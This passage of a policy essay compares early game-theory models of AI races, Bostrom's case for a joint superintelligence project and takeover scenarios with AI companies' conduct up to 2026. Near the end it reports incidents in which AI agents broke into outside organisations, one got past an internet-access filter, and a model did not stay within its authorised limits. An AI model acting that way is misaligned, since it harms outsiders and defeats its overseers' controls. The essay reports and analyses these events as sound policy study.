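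Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that neither built superintelligence, but would race if it expected the other to race. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than one in nine. They infer that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

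How good verification must be depends on the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 8, a state would need to be more than 33% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth 9.5, more than 67%. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In another example, an American government puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10% and considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will not build one. If war and the abuse of power at home raised the danger of racing to 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure. The case for imperfect verification is therefore strongest for governments that already regard racing as very dangerous.

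*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also examines whether self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. It stays closer to the 2013 model, since safety still reduces speed, but each country can only pause completely or race with a safety level of 0.85. The prize for winning and the uncertainty about who would win can vary. The fixed choice reflects how governments might decide, but it rules out rivals repeatedly undercutting each other until safety is far lower. A country that compares a pause with a 15% risk may therefore underestimate how dangerous the race could become. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate for everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

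*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, it lowers the value of coming first and of coming second by the same amount. The advantage of coming first therefore stays the same, and the competitors hurry however bad the catastrophe would be. This is correct if somebody will build AGI anyway and the danger is the same whoever does it. It doesn't hold if one country's restraint makes the other more likely to stop, which is the possibility that Katzke and Futerman rely on.

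### The number of firms again

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines how the number of competitors affects risk. Each firm in its model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The paper finds no case like the one in the 2013 model where five teams were safer than two.

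The model also has a critical number of firms, above which building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it, yet the firms still race. A firm that drops out remains exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why someone would call for strict regulation while investing heavily in the race. The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it, extra resources increase the danger.

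Dziuda and her co-authors explain in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if one firm can credibly commit to slower, safer work, its rivals slow down too. A government could also enter the race with its own project that put safety before speed. This could encourage private firms to be more careful, but the project would have to stay cautious while its competitors moved ahead.

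## Bostrom's case for a joint project, 2014

A cautious project can restrain its rivals only while it keeps up with them, but rivals who built AGI together would not have to keep up with each other. Nick Bostrom made the fullest early case for such a joint project in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. He first asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and later what competitors could gain by collaborating.

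### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to dominate the whole world, and "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. He argued that whether a project gains such an advantage depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will necessarily get far ahead. If the length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

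Bostrom described a crossover, the point after which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the outside world do. Because progress may be slow at first and fast at the end, a project can reach strong superintelligence before a rival reaches the crossover, even if its lead is shorter than the whole takeoff. In his example, a project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If it started six months before its rival, it finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Any lead of more than three months would let it finish before the rival reaches that point.

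A growth model in the book shows how a fixed gap in time can become an enormous gap in ability. The rate of improvement is the effort applied to the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose that people supply a constant effort *c*, the AI supplies effort equal to its own ability *I*, and the difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Then:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

Bostrom ignored the AI's own contribution in the period before the crossover, when its ability doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If a second project follows the same path six months behind, the leader is 26% more capable than its rival when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader's ability has grown a thousandfold from that point, it is about 260 times as capable as its rival.

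Bostrom offered the equation only as an illustration. It gives infinite ability at 18 months, so it must fail before then. The runaway gap depends on improvement becoming easier as the AI improves. In another of his examples, the difficulty of improvement stays constant and ability grows exponentially. A six-month lead then makes the leader a fixed number of times more capable than its rival, however long the race lasts.

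Copying could also keep the gap small. Bostrom compared it to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist but not those sheltered close behind. A cyclist who drops too far back loses that shelter, and a project too far behind may be unable to understand or use the leader's advances. He thought an AI-run project might leak less, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But like Shulman and Armstrong, he conceded that the AI itself could be especially easy to steal.

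### How far ahead past leaders were

To judge how large a lead is realistic, Bostrom estimated how long the second superpower took to match the first in six Cold War technologies.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
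| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. But the six cases do not cluster around a typical value, since three of the lags are four months or less and the other three are at least three years. The cases support his claim that two projects are unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. They are much less informative about a takeoff of about a year, because five of the six lags exceed the three months in his example, but two of those by only a month.

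The estimates also depend on what counts as catching up, as Bostrom acknowledged. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb is measured to a Soviet test in 1955, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, only nine months after the American test. The one-month lag for spaceflight is the gap between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's short flight, which did not reach orbit. The first American orbited ten months after Gagarin.

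None of the six is software. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison, because they need no new factories or launch sites. Academics published two central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Secrecy preserved the British lead of several years, and the academics did not know they were behind.

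China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, but the lags between the first developer of a technology and its rivals have narrowed over the centuries. Bostrom doubted that these lags would disappear unless competitors deliberately coordinated. Some teams have better people or better luck, and even a rival that can watch the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach.

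### Whether governments would notice

Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also steal a foreign project, bribe its staff or destroy it. These actions all depend on governments recognising such projects, and in 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be making much effort to find them.

Tracking the leaders would be fairly easy, because an agency could watch the few best-funded projects. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder. Like McGinnis, Bostrom thought a personal computer was enough for AI research, though he pointed out that capable researchers usually leave a trail of papers, conference talks, degrees and messages to colleagues. A secret project could pose as an ordinary software company. Only experts who studied its code would detect this, and there would be too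 few of them to check many companies.

He also worried that officials would fail to understand what they found. The subject might become a religious or political taboo, or officials might associate it with charlatans. Companies might lobby against anyone who cast doubt on a profitable business. Even the Manhattan Project took extraordinary persistence to start. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt still doubted the project's importance when it was at full scale. A joint project would require convincing several governments at about the same time.

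Bostrom thought activists might plan mainly for the case where governments remain oblivious, even if they expected governments to take control in the end, because private individuals have the most influence in that case. This advice may make a joint project less likely, since only governments could create one on the scale he had in mind.

### What the Baruch Plan offered

A project with a decisive advantage could form what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency might be a democracy, a tyranny, an AI or a set of self-enforcing global rules. He thought the United States might have been able to create a singleton while it alone had nuclear weapons. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

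In 1946, the American government proposed a gentler approach, the Baruch Plan. The United States would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes over nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment for breaking the agreement. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.

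In any joint project between rivals, if each side has a veto, one that cheats can use it to protect itself, and if neither does, the side with fewer friends has to trust the majority. The 1946 case also fits poorly with Bostrom's later argument that the leader in a race will be the hardest party to persuade, since the United States was ahead and made the offer, and the Soviet Union refused it. Accepting would have required the Soviet Union to stop before it had learned to build a bomb, while the Americans kept their knowledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly judges that recent proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy.

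Bostrom thought a future leader with superintelligence would be more likely to seize control than the United States had been in the 1940s. Conquest then would have killed an almost unthinkable number of people. A government that could disarm every other country without hurting anyone would find conquest far more tempting. He added that it might be hard to object morally if the government used its power to set up a fair and representative world government, but rivals could not know in advance that it would.

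### What collaboration would change

In Bostrom's account, a race exists whenever the people running one project fear that a rival will overtake them, even if there is no rival. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. A joint project would therefore slow down only if its sponsors were confident that nobody was secretly working on a rival.

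With that confidence they could take more time and spend more on safety. Bostrom supported this with a simplified summary of the 2013 race model's results. He wrote that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario and that the models are "unequivocal" that information is bad on average, but the formulas contain exceptions to both claims. His main point still holds, because teams that share one project and its results have no reason to undercut each other on safety.

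Some people would not welcome the extra time. Bostrom gave an example in which 1% of the population dies each year and an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance of causing extinction. If the explosion goes well, it could greatly extend the lives of everyone still alive. Somebody who cares only about people living now might therefore accept a 21% risk of extinction to have the explosion happen a year sooner. A project that represented all those people would not necessarily choose to wait.

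Bostrom also argued that collaboration would make war less likely. Like Gubrud, he feared that rivals in a race might be tempted to strike first, but he thought most of the expected harm from a race came from neglected precautions. A race between companies or university teams, which would probably not involve much violence, might therefore be almost as bad as one between states.

Bostrom also claimed that collaborators could share ideas about the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. Tomasik objected that rivals also keep their ideas about capability to themselves, so a race with less sharing is less safe but also slower. He could not tell which effect was larger. He wrote that Bostrom did not mention this, but Bostrom did concede in a note that sharing capability ideas would to some extent cancel the benefit of sharing ideas about control.

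Tomasik's objection is strong against loose cooperation but weaker against a project that can control its own pace. Suppose that powerful AI is ten years away and a solution to the control problem is twelve, and that sharing ideas cuts both times by a fifth. The AI then arrives after eight years and the solution after 9.6, which is still too late. Teams that share ideas but keep racing would gain little from this, while a single project without serious rivals could wait the extra 1.6 years for the solution.

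### Sharing the benefits

Bostrom expected a broad collaboration to spread the benefits more widely, because each sponsor would insist on a fair share and outsiders would be more likely to have friends or relatives on the inside. Also, if 90% of the world's people already belonged to the project, they could bring everyone else up to their own level by giving up no more than 10% of what they had. He thought fairness required sharing of this kind, because a project that builds superintelligence endangers everybody, including people who never agreed to the risk.

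Bostrom's argument from self-interest was that the benefits could be more than anyone would need. If the observable universe is uninhabited, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living person. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, even though the average is the same. A guaranteed share should therefore appeal to rivals more than a gamble on everything.

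Bostrom recognised that his argument for sharing the gains from a joint project fails for people who want to be richer than everyone else, since they cannot all succeed. It also fails for a utilitarian who thinks a billion galaxies could hold a billion times as many happy lives as one. Governments may care about rank even more than individuals do, and a state that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival gains little from a deal that enriches both equally.

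### One project behind closed doors

Collaboration could be as simple as two AI teams pooling their work, or two companies merging or buying shares in each other. At the largest scale, many states would sponsor one project. Bostrom cited the particle-physics laboratory CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station as successful precedents, but noted that their members had joined mainly to share the costs. A country that thought it could build superintelligence alone would have much less reason to share. Another country might join only to pass what it learned to a secret project at home.

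Bostrom thought the project would have to be extremely tightly controlled. The scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the world through a single supervised channel. He considered this level of security almost unattainable in 2014, but thought that better lie detection and surveillance might make it possible later in the century. A project with broad sponsorship could still have a small staff. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor it, represented by the United Nations General Assembly, and it could employ one scientist.

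Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned the plan in comments published in March 2015 in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the part of the book on collaboration. He pointed out that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if AI develops through long and gradual work, because it would be hard to keep scientists isolated for decades and outside researchers would keep making progress. The plan therefore suits a fast takeoff best, but Bostrom thought governments might fail to see a fast takeoff coming.

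A software developer in the same discussion doubted that a large international team would write good software. He preferred a small core team in one place, with outside teams studying its work and searching for faults. This would give the sponsors an independent check, which is hard to get with a sealed laboratory. It would also give every outside team detailed knowledge of the design, which would increase the danger of leaks.

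Rival governments would need a good deal of trust to begin a joint project. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share planned US missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, objecting that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, although all four were allies. Bostrom inferred that countries might have to build a close relationship before they could share such an important technology.

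Rival states may need less trust to cooperate on more limited work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recounts that in 1988, two years after the Reykjavik summit, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions. Both countries wanted to be able to check a treaty that limited the size of such tests, and the instruments gave neither a military advantage. Superintelligence would give an enormous military advantage, so the experiment is a better precedent for joint work on verification than for a joint AGI project.

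If the project succeeded, its sponsors would have to control something more powerful than any of them, and some might try to take it over. Bostrom described a natural check on such conspiracies. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 may later exclude the other 25, so everyone has some reason to respect the existing rules. But he noted that people might by then have reliable new ways to bind themselves to an agreement, which conspirators could also use. An obedient superintelligence would weaken the check further, because whoever gave it orders would need fewer human accomplices.

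The sponsors could also refuse to let the project govern anyone and keep the world divided into independent states. That would reduce the danger of tyranny, but it might also allow rivalry to resume with much more powerful technology. Bostrom therefore thought greater cooperation after the transition was generally desirable.

### A promise made early

Bostrom thought collaboration should start as early as possible, while nobody knows who would win a race. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two governments can either race, with a 30% chance of disaster, or share a joint project, with a 5% chance of disaster and half the benefits for each. Each government values the full benefits at 1, half of them at 0.5, and a loss or a disaster at 0. The joint project is then worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 to each government, and racing is worth 0.7 times its chance of winning. Evenly matched governments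 do better by joining, because racing is worth only 0.35 to each, but a government that is more than about 68% sure of winning does better by racing.

The argument about galaxies strengthens the case for joining. If half the benefits are worth 71% as much as all of them, a government should join unless it is about 96% sure of winning. Real governments would also have to agree on these numbers, and a government in the lead tends to be optimistic about both its own safety and its chances of winning.

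Few governments will sign an early formal agreement about a technology they do not yet take seriously, and early collaboration might bring the technology closer. Bostrom therefore proposed to begin with a moral norm, which he called the common good principle. It would allow people to develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that individuals and organisations would adopt it voluntarily, and that governments would later turn it into laws and treaties with verifiable requirements.

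A company could apply the principle through a windfall clause, promising to distribute any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year equally to everyone. States could make a similar promise about any output beyond 90% of the world economy. Such promises are easy to make because the people making them hardly expect to reach the threshold, but for the same reason they are poor evidence that a winner would pay. A reader in the 2015 discussion thought that everyone would support the principle in advance and that whoever gained the lead would then refuse to share. Courts might make a company keep its promise, but nobody could enforce one against a project with a decisive strategic advantage.

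### Other ways to end the danger

Daniel Dewey, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, compared international coordination with other strategies. His first list, in the May 2014 slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014), was rather different from his final one. It included safety engineering, regulation and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance. Dewey thought a complete plan was probably too hard to make, and recommended gradual work to leave future people better informed, better coordinated and more knowledgeable about safety.

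Dewey (2015) made the fuller comparison after Bostrom's book, in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*. He began by observing that if every AI project carries some risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until the period of risk ends. A draft seems to have been circulating by mid-2015, and the Future of Humanity Institute announced the paper that December. Some later writers date it to 2016, when the printed volume appeared.

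If ten projects each have a 2% chance of causing extinction every year, the chance of surviving is 82% after one year and 36% after five. If five of the ten merge into one, the chance of surviving five years rises to 55%. A joint project cannot end the danger just by being careful. It also has to include the remaining projects, stop them or protect the world from what they build.

Dewey found four kinds of strategy that might end the period of risk:

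- international coordination, in which governments together restrict or take over dangerous AI development
- a sovereign AI, which acts on its own to prevent disasters
- an AI-empowered project, whose members use AI to gain enough power to stop everyone else
- some other technology that gives its owner a decisive advantage

Goertzel's AI Nanny would be a sovereign AI. Bostrom's joint project would start as international coordination, but if it succeeded, its sponsors would have to choose between the next two strategies or maintain a ban by ordinary means. Dewey argued that any strategy must still work if governments get involved, since they may nationalise or restrict projects. He argued that it must also allow for the added difficulty of controlling an AI once it is built, and for projects that are unwilling or unable to take safety precautions.

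International coordination is the only one of the four options that does not require anyone to win a technological race first. It can begin before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. The other three require less diplomacy, but a government that pursued any of them alone would alarm its rivals, as it would by building a Nanny.

### Joint projects in recent proposals

Two recent proposals take opposite approaches to the problem of outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a project led by the United States with its allies, and accepts competition with China. A larger lead would let the project spend more time on security and testing. The allies would have some bargaining power because they could start their own project. The European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five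 to seven years, with CERN as the model.

The history Bostrom reviews suggests that allies could create such a project more easily than rivals could. Whether an allied project would make the race safer depends on how the excluded country reacts. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If the alliance raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level would stay at 0.5.

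*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to Bostrom's idea. It describes the present race as one whose competitors want to slow down, or claim to, but fear being overtaken. A single global project would let them decide together how much to spend on safety. The important difference is that governments would first agree to limit AI. The project would be one way of eventually relaxing those limits, which would still bind everyone outside the project.

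This order meets Dewey's requirement better than a joint project that simply tries to win. The project can't replace arms control, however, because governments would need a working treaty before they could safely start it. According to the proposal itself, the project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any single member state. A treaty would give the members time to design safeguards against that, but it would not settle who should have the final say.

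*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presents joint safety research as more promising, since it might succeed even if every larger scheme fails. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. Governments could start this research without merging their projects or agreeing on who should govern the result. They would still have to decide which findings were safe to share, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a rival.

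## How the early assumptions compare with the AI competition since 2015

By early December 2026, no treaty limited AGI development, and no rival governments had merged their projects. Companies were building the most advanced AI systems and overtaking one another every few weeks or months. Their conduct since 2015 is some evidence about who races, how far ahead the leaders get and what happens to safety, though none has gained the decisive advantage that the early writers imagined.

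### Companies in the lead

Shulman and Armstrong imagined a government effort like the Manhattan Project, and Tomasik and Bostrom expected governments to take over private projects that came close to AGI. So far, companies have kept control of their projects. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests into one measure of a model's abilities. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

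The American government has acted more as a customer and promoter than as a developer. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a meeting between officials and 24 technology companies about an order for federal science agencies to adopt AI. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the country's intelligence chief. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead.

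None of this refutes the early forecast, which was about what governments would do once AGI was close. Governments also compete through their companies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and officials and analysts quoted in the press describe a future shaped by either American or Chinese AI. The 2013 race model gives each team a single level of enmity toward all its rivals, but an American company may care little whether another American company wins, while the US government cares a great deal whether China does.

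Some of the companies' founders knew the early work. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference run by the Singularity Institute, and he became an early investor. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that year, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015. In an email to Musk that May, later made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI that December.

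This is Drexler's argument for winning the race, applied to a company instead of a hostile state. It led people who feared that the wrong group would win to set up another group, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's preference for local action. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Each new company may have been more careful than the ones its founders feared, but it also added to the competition.

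In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise resembles the mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommended in 2013, but the charter does not cite their paper, and the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from it.

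### Leads of weeks and months

The early writers thought a lot about how far ahead a leader might get. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to Epoch figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

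Countries have been further apart than companies. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones.

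So far, the AI competition looks more like what Hanson expected than what Yudkowsky did. Useful methods spread, several companies can afford to try them, and no company stays ahead for long. But Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that does most of the work of improving itself, which could turn today's small leads into large ones. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at the ordinary pace, and a seven-month lead almost six years.

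In Bostrom's example of a takeoff that lasts a year, a leader more than three months ahead finishes before its rival reaches the crossover. A company that overtakes the leading model after seven weeks is not that far behind, so two American companies might go through such a takeoff together, with neither gaining a decisive lead. Even the smallest gap between American and Chinese models was longer than three months, so in this example the United States would have a decisive lead over China, as long as China could not steal or copy the system. These gaps are between released models, however. A company that thought it was near an intelligence explosion might release nothing, and its rivals would then have less to learn from.

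The Epoch index measures what companies have built after spending time on safety, which is closer to a team's score in the 2013 model, *c* − *s*, than to its capability, *c*. In the model's public-information case, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the runner-up's enmity, so the short leads on the index don't show that companies are taking few precautions.

In the equilibrium with public information, the two scores are equal unless the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe. In the earlier example with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both teams have a score of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the runner-up's capability is 0.7 instead, both have a score of 0.6 and the risk is 80%. A ranking of finished systems would show a close race in both cases. To tell which case is closer to reality, one would need to know how much faster each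 company could have gone without its precautions.

### What competitors can see

Companies know much more about each other than the teams in the model's private-information case do. They can pay to test a rival's new AI system on the day it comes out, and public benchmarks let outsiders compare the results. Spending on chips and data centres is also hard to hide.

AI companies know less about a rival's unreleased work and how carefully the rival is doing it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes several promises that depend on what its competitors are doing, but admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether the conditions apply. Nobody knows how far away AGI is or which methods will achieve it, either. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this kind of ignorance was close to the real state of AI research, and it is the safest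 case in their model.

The competition therefore combines the model's cases. Companies know a lot about each other's current products, little about each other's unreleased systems, and almost nothing about how far they are from AGI. As AGI gets closer, they should become better able to judge that distance, and any protection that comes from not knowing it should shrink.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing how the perplexity of its base models had changed over the years, and asked other companies to do the same. A base model is a language model before the later training that turns it into a product. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI suggested that companies could use the figures to control the pace of development.

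In the 2013 model, publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes a slower pace easier to maintain. OpenAI's proposal therefore makes sense if companies expect to monitor and respond to each other for years, but starting it in the last months of a race would be risky. The measure is also incomplete because it would miss improvements from training after the base model, so a company could appear slow while improving quickly by other means.

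### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The early writers' main fear was that competitors would give up precautions to save time. Outsiders can rarely see this happen, but two leading companies have written down how their precautions depend on what others do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, requires safeguards during development too. But if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and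 it must then:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

The last condition prevents the simplest kind of undercutting. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not lower their safeguards step by step in response to each other, as teams in the 2013 model can, because neither could go below the other. But both could lower their safeguards in response to a third company, and do so again if that company became more careless. The least careful developer with a dangerous model therefore sets the lower limit for everyone else.

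The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is available, each additional one may add little danger. If each of ten companies added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each could call its own contribution small, but together they would add about five points. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI does have to announce any use of the clause, so the public should at least find out.

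Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. The new version drops this requirement and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

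In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can do so. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when it has no clear lead and some competitor with such a model cannot make a strong safety argument.

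Anthropic's promise about a lead has the same form as the 2013 model, in which a team far ahead can be safe and still win, but a team barely ahead can't. Because a typical leading model stays on top for seven weeks, Anthropic will seldom be able to say that no competitor is close. The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of taking strong precautions, all five would do so only about a third of the time. But this promise is also the most hopeful part of the policy. A company that will be careful if its rivals are careful is like a player in a stag hunt who prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, and an outside regulator could assure it that they will. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

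Anthropic said it changed its policy because it thought rivals were likely to go ahead without strong safeguards, although it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". This illustrates Bostrom's earlier argument that a project can be in a race merely because it fears being overtaken. But the explanation is Anthropic's own, and competition is a convenient reason to give for dropping a promise that had become burdensome. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, emphasises that the company abandoned many earlier commitments. The new policy does add some duties that don't depend on rivals, such as publishing a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

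Both documents are about what the companies may do, and they don't show that either company has become less careful. There is some more direct evidence about OpenAI. When it published its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Leads had shrunk from a year to weeks over roughly the same period, which is consistent with a closer race leaving less time for testing. But OpenAI also had reason to test faster because new training methods had made improvements quicker and releases more frequent, and it was automating many of its tests. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, and the reports of them don't establish whether competition was the cause.

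### The pauses of 2026

The companies have also sometimes slowed down when they could have continued, which seems inconsistent with the most pessimistic readings of the early work. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which the company was testing for hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August.

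Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

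These delays were a significant disadvantage, since two weeks is more than a quarter of the time that a typical model spends at the top of the Epoch index. They also show that a company can react to new evidence in the middle of a race, whereas a team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level only once.

The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence about the danger that worried Shulman and Armstrong, a system that behaves well until it is powerful. Both companies paused after their systems had attacked outsiders or escaped restrictions. A system that does either is a poor product and may bring lawsuits and investigations, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused. No leading company is yet known to have given up several months because of a danger that its own tests could not detect.

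The pauses were also short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have used the time to fix the problem, so the delay was not necessarily pointless.

Some company leaders asked for a slower race so that they would not have to stop alone. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

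If these statements are sincere, the competitors are closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that secretly preferred to race would also have reason to make them, so the endorsements matter less than the evaluators, who could let rivals learn about each other's precautions without relying on each other's statements. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation. Amodei had by then published a second essay with five proposals for legislation.

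### Agreements without limits on speed

The American government's main agreement with AI companies is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI and does not mean AI far beyond human ability. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees to oversee the work.

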